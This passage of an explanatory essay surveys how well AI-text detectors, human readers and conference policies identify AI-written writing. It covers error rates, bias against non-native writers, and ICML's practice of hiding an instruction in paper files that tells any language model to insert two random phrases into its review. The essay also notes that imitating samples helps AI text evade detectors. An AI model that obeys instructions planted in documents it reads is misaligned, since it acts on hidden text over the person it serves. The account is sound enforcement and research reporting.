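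The rules are also less clear. Ordinary chess forbids all engine help during a game, while many rules on writing allow AI to correct grammar or polish sentences. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that detectors' errors depend on what counts as AI-generated, and recommends building detectors for specific uses. For example, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if only 2% of the words changed. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so it could classify the same lightly edited text as human.

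### How often detectors are wrong

Commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. Pangram flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI passages. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of AI ones. An older free detector flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

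These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each threshold separately for each genre to get the best results on the same passages. A teacher has to choose a threshold before knowing who wrote the essays. In a stricter comparison that capped false positives at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. It used 495 human passages by 99 published authors. Three newer AI models wrote 297 passages from short prompts. To write another 297, they read five passages by one of the authors and imitated the style.

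| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Finding no false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or higher if a detector tends to misjudge particular writers. The passages also came from established writers, so the result may not apply to students. The misses show more clearly that a user can greatly improve the chance of escaping detection just by giving the model a few samples to imitate.

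AI detectors wrongly flag human writing more often when AI has edited it. Saha and colleagues took 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had AI models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. The detector Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, identified 95.8% and flagged 1%. But when AI had only improved the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews, Pangram classified 3.1% of them as AI-written and GPTZero classified 3.4%.

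Many conferences allow such polishing. If reviewers polished all of the roughly 75,000 reviews at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning meeting, Pangram would wrongly label about 2,300 as AI-written. Under a complete ban on AI, the same labels would be correct. The detector's false-positive rate therefore depends partly on the conference's rule about AI use.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false accusations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two free detectors on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022 and found that their false positives were practically independent. Both flagged the same page only 0.3% of the time, although their near independence implies that at least one of them flagged more than 5% of pages by itself. However, requiring agreement also lets AI text escape whenever either detector misses it.

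### Which honest writers detectors flag

The best-known evidence of detector bias comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, reproduced in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but almost none by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT improved the word choice in the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that real AI help made the essays look more human.

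The study's 61% false-positive rate describes the detectors of 2023, though Goldbach (2026) still cites it as evidence against detectors in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and the share was no higher for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive programme may write better English than the people in the 2023 study, but the result is good evidence that the bias is not inevitable.

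Free detectors can still be very unfair. Park and colleagues tested detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one free detector flagged 81% of human-written passages in Kazakh. A university that downloads a detector without testing it on its own students' writing could wrongly accuse most of them.

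Some autistic writers also report frequent false accusations of using AI. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 posts from autism forums and general forums on Reddit. The study's detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. That detector was built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so the small difference reveals little about current detectors.

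Teachers' own suspicions, as well as detectors, may contribute to unequal accusations. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork, though nobody checked whether the accusations were false. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

### Whether readers can tell

Readers without much practice often do little better than chance. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly classified an average of 2.7 texts out of four, when guessing would have given two. Urologists who judged research abstracts in *Confidence without consensus?* were right 49.3% of the time.

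Experience with AI writing makes people much better at detecting it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles, half of them AI-written, to five people who often used AI for writing. Their majority vote misclassified only one article. Four people who had little experience with AI writing wrongly flagged about half of the human articles they saw as AI-written, and were confident in their answers.

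Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One recognised only 17% of a newer model's articles as AI-written, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the final batch as AI-written. A student whose essay is read by a single teacher does not have the protection of a five-person vote. The AI articles also came from models released in 2024, so the experts might do worse on articles from current models.

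Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays from their own programme. Given one essay that GPTZero classified as AI and one it classified as human, the officers would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays the officers suspected.

The programme banned AI but did not screen for it. Even so, each AI-written essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants may explain part of this. If officers did mark down essays they suspected, honest applicants probably lost points too. Unlike Miura, who could hand over his phone for examination, they would have had no chance to respond, because they would not have known they were suspected.

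### Hidden instructions and rejected papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to detect some AI use without judging style. In 2026 it assigned each reviewer either to a complete ban on language models or to a rule that allowed them only for understanding papers and polishing reviews. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file that told any language model reading it to include in the review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

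The organisers put the probability that even one review under the ban would contain both phrases by chance at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every match. They found 795 violations and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. The phrases are evidence of what the person did, like a phone found in a toilet cubicle, whereas a detector's score measures only how closely the text resembles AI writing.

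The method mainly catches careless users. A reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the output, and some models ignored the instruction. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases appeared in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of reviewers subject to it admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used a language model. The true share may be higher, since the survey was voluntary and excluded people the organisers had caught.

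Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, which is rare for rules on AI use. They took reviewers who would accept either rule and randomly assigned each to the ban or the permissive rule. Pangram classified 48% of the reviews under the ban as fully human, compared with 35% under the permissive rule. The ban therefore reduced AI use but fell far short of ending it. Some of the reviews flagged under the ban may reflect detector errors or the use of grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

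NeurIPS used a detector, Pangram, to check its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rule allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram scored each paper by the share of its passages that appeared AI-written (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, normally without appeal. They requested draft histories for another 123 to show that AI had not supplied the substance.

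The organisers checked the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none reached even the lowest score used for rejection. This suggests that it would rarely cause papers written without AI to be rejected. They tested permitted editing on only ten short samples. Pangram flagged none of them, but with so few samples, it could still flag up to about a quarter of such passages. Saha and colleagues note that if errors were independent, they would rarely affect most of a long paper, but an author's style could cause the same error throughout.

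For some papers with slightly lower scores, the organisers treated another rejected paper by the same author as additional evidence. But if the detector wrongly flags an author's style as AI-written, it will probably do so in both papers, so the two results are not independent. For the same reason, Regan requires supporting evidence in chess to be independent of the moves.

### Supervised exams, drafts and disclosure

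*Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reports that some universities in the United States are giving up on detection. In England, the regulator expects universities to make assessments "secure", which in many cases will mean exams without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026).

Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) explain in *Making AI work for students* that the regulator's research drew on the views of more than 300 students and staff. According to Goldbach, the research found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assignments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. This is a good reason to change the assignments, but opinions can't show whether supervised exams measure students' abilities better. An exam may also be a poor test of skills such as planning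 a long piece of research.

Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism detectors, wants universities to assess drafts and have students defend their work. Drafts can help an honest student answer an accusation, but a dishonest student can retype an AI's text and add false revisions. Questions about the work are harder to prepare for, but they only test whether the student understands it, and a student could learn to explain an essay that AI wrote.

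Disclosure rules ask people to report their own AI use. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, required this in 2026. It allowed careful, disclosed use but said it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. Such a rule gives people a reason to be honest only if readers don't hold the disclosure against them. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees said they had concealed AI use at work.

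Capping the number of papers each author may submit could keep reviewers from being overwhelmed by AI-written papers without requiring anyone to identify AI text. But it would also limit productive authors who had not used AI.

### Permitting AI openly

Correspondence chess avoids having to detect engines by allowing them. Peer review could do the same, since its purpose is to judge and improve papers, not to test reviewers. In 2026, the AAAI conference gave every main-track paper a clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026).

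The ICML trial gives this proposal some support. Conference organisers accepted 26.5% of papers under the permissive rule and 27.0% of comparable papers under the ban. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer and were rated slightly higher in quality, although their length may partly explain the higher ratings. But the trial compared limited permission with a ban that many reviewers ignored. It also can't show what would happen if reviewers left the whole judgment to AI.

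Allowing some AI use also doesn't remove the need for detection. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% of reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking a language model to assess the paper. Some were unsure what the rule allowed. Correspondence chess avoids this problem because it doesn't limit how much players may rely on engines.

The main objection to allowing AI is that it changes what a task tests. Isley and colleagues found that admissions essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and especially among international applicants. If a programme allowed AI, essays would show less about how well applicants write unaided. They could still describe applicants' experience and reasons for applying, and weak English would matter less. That might suit a public policy programme, but not a writing course.

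An employer whose staff use AI every day may learn more from watching candidates work with it than from banning it. The task then has to be hard enough that candidates can improve on the AI's first answer. Otherwise nearly everyone will submit equally good work, much as nearly every game in top correspondence chess is now a draw.
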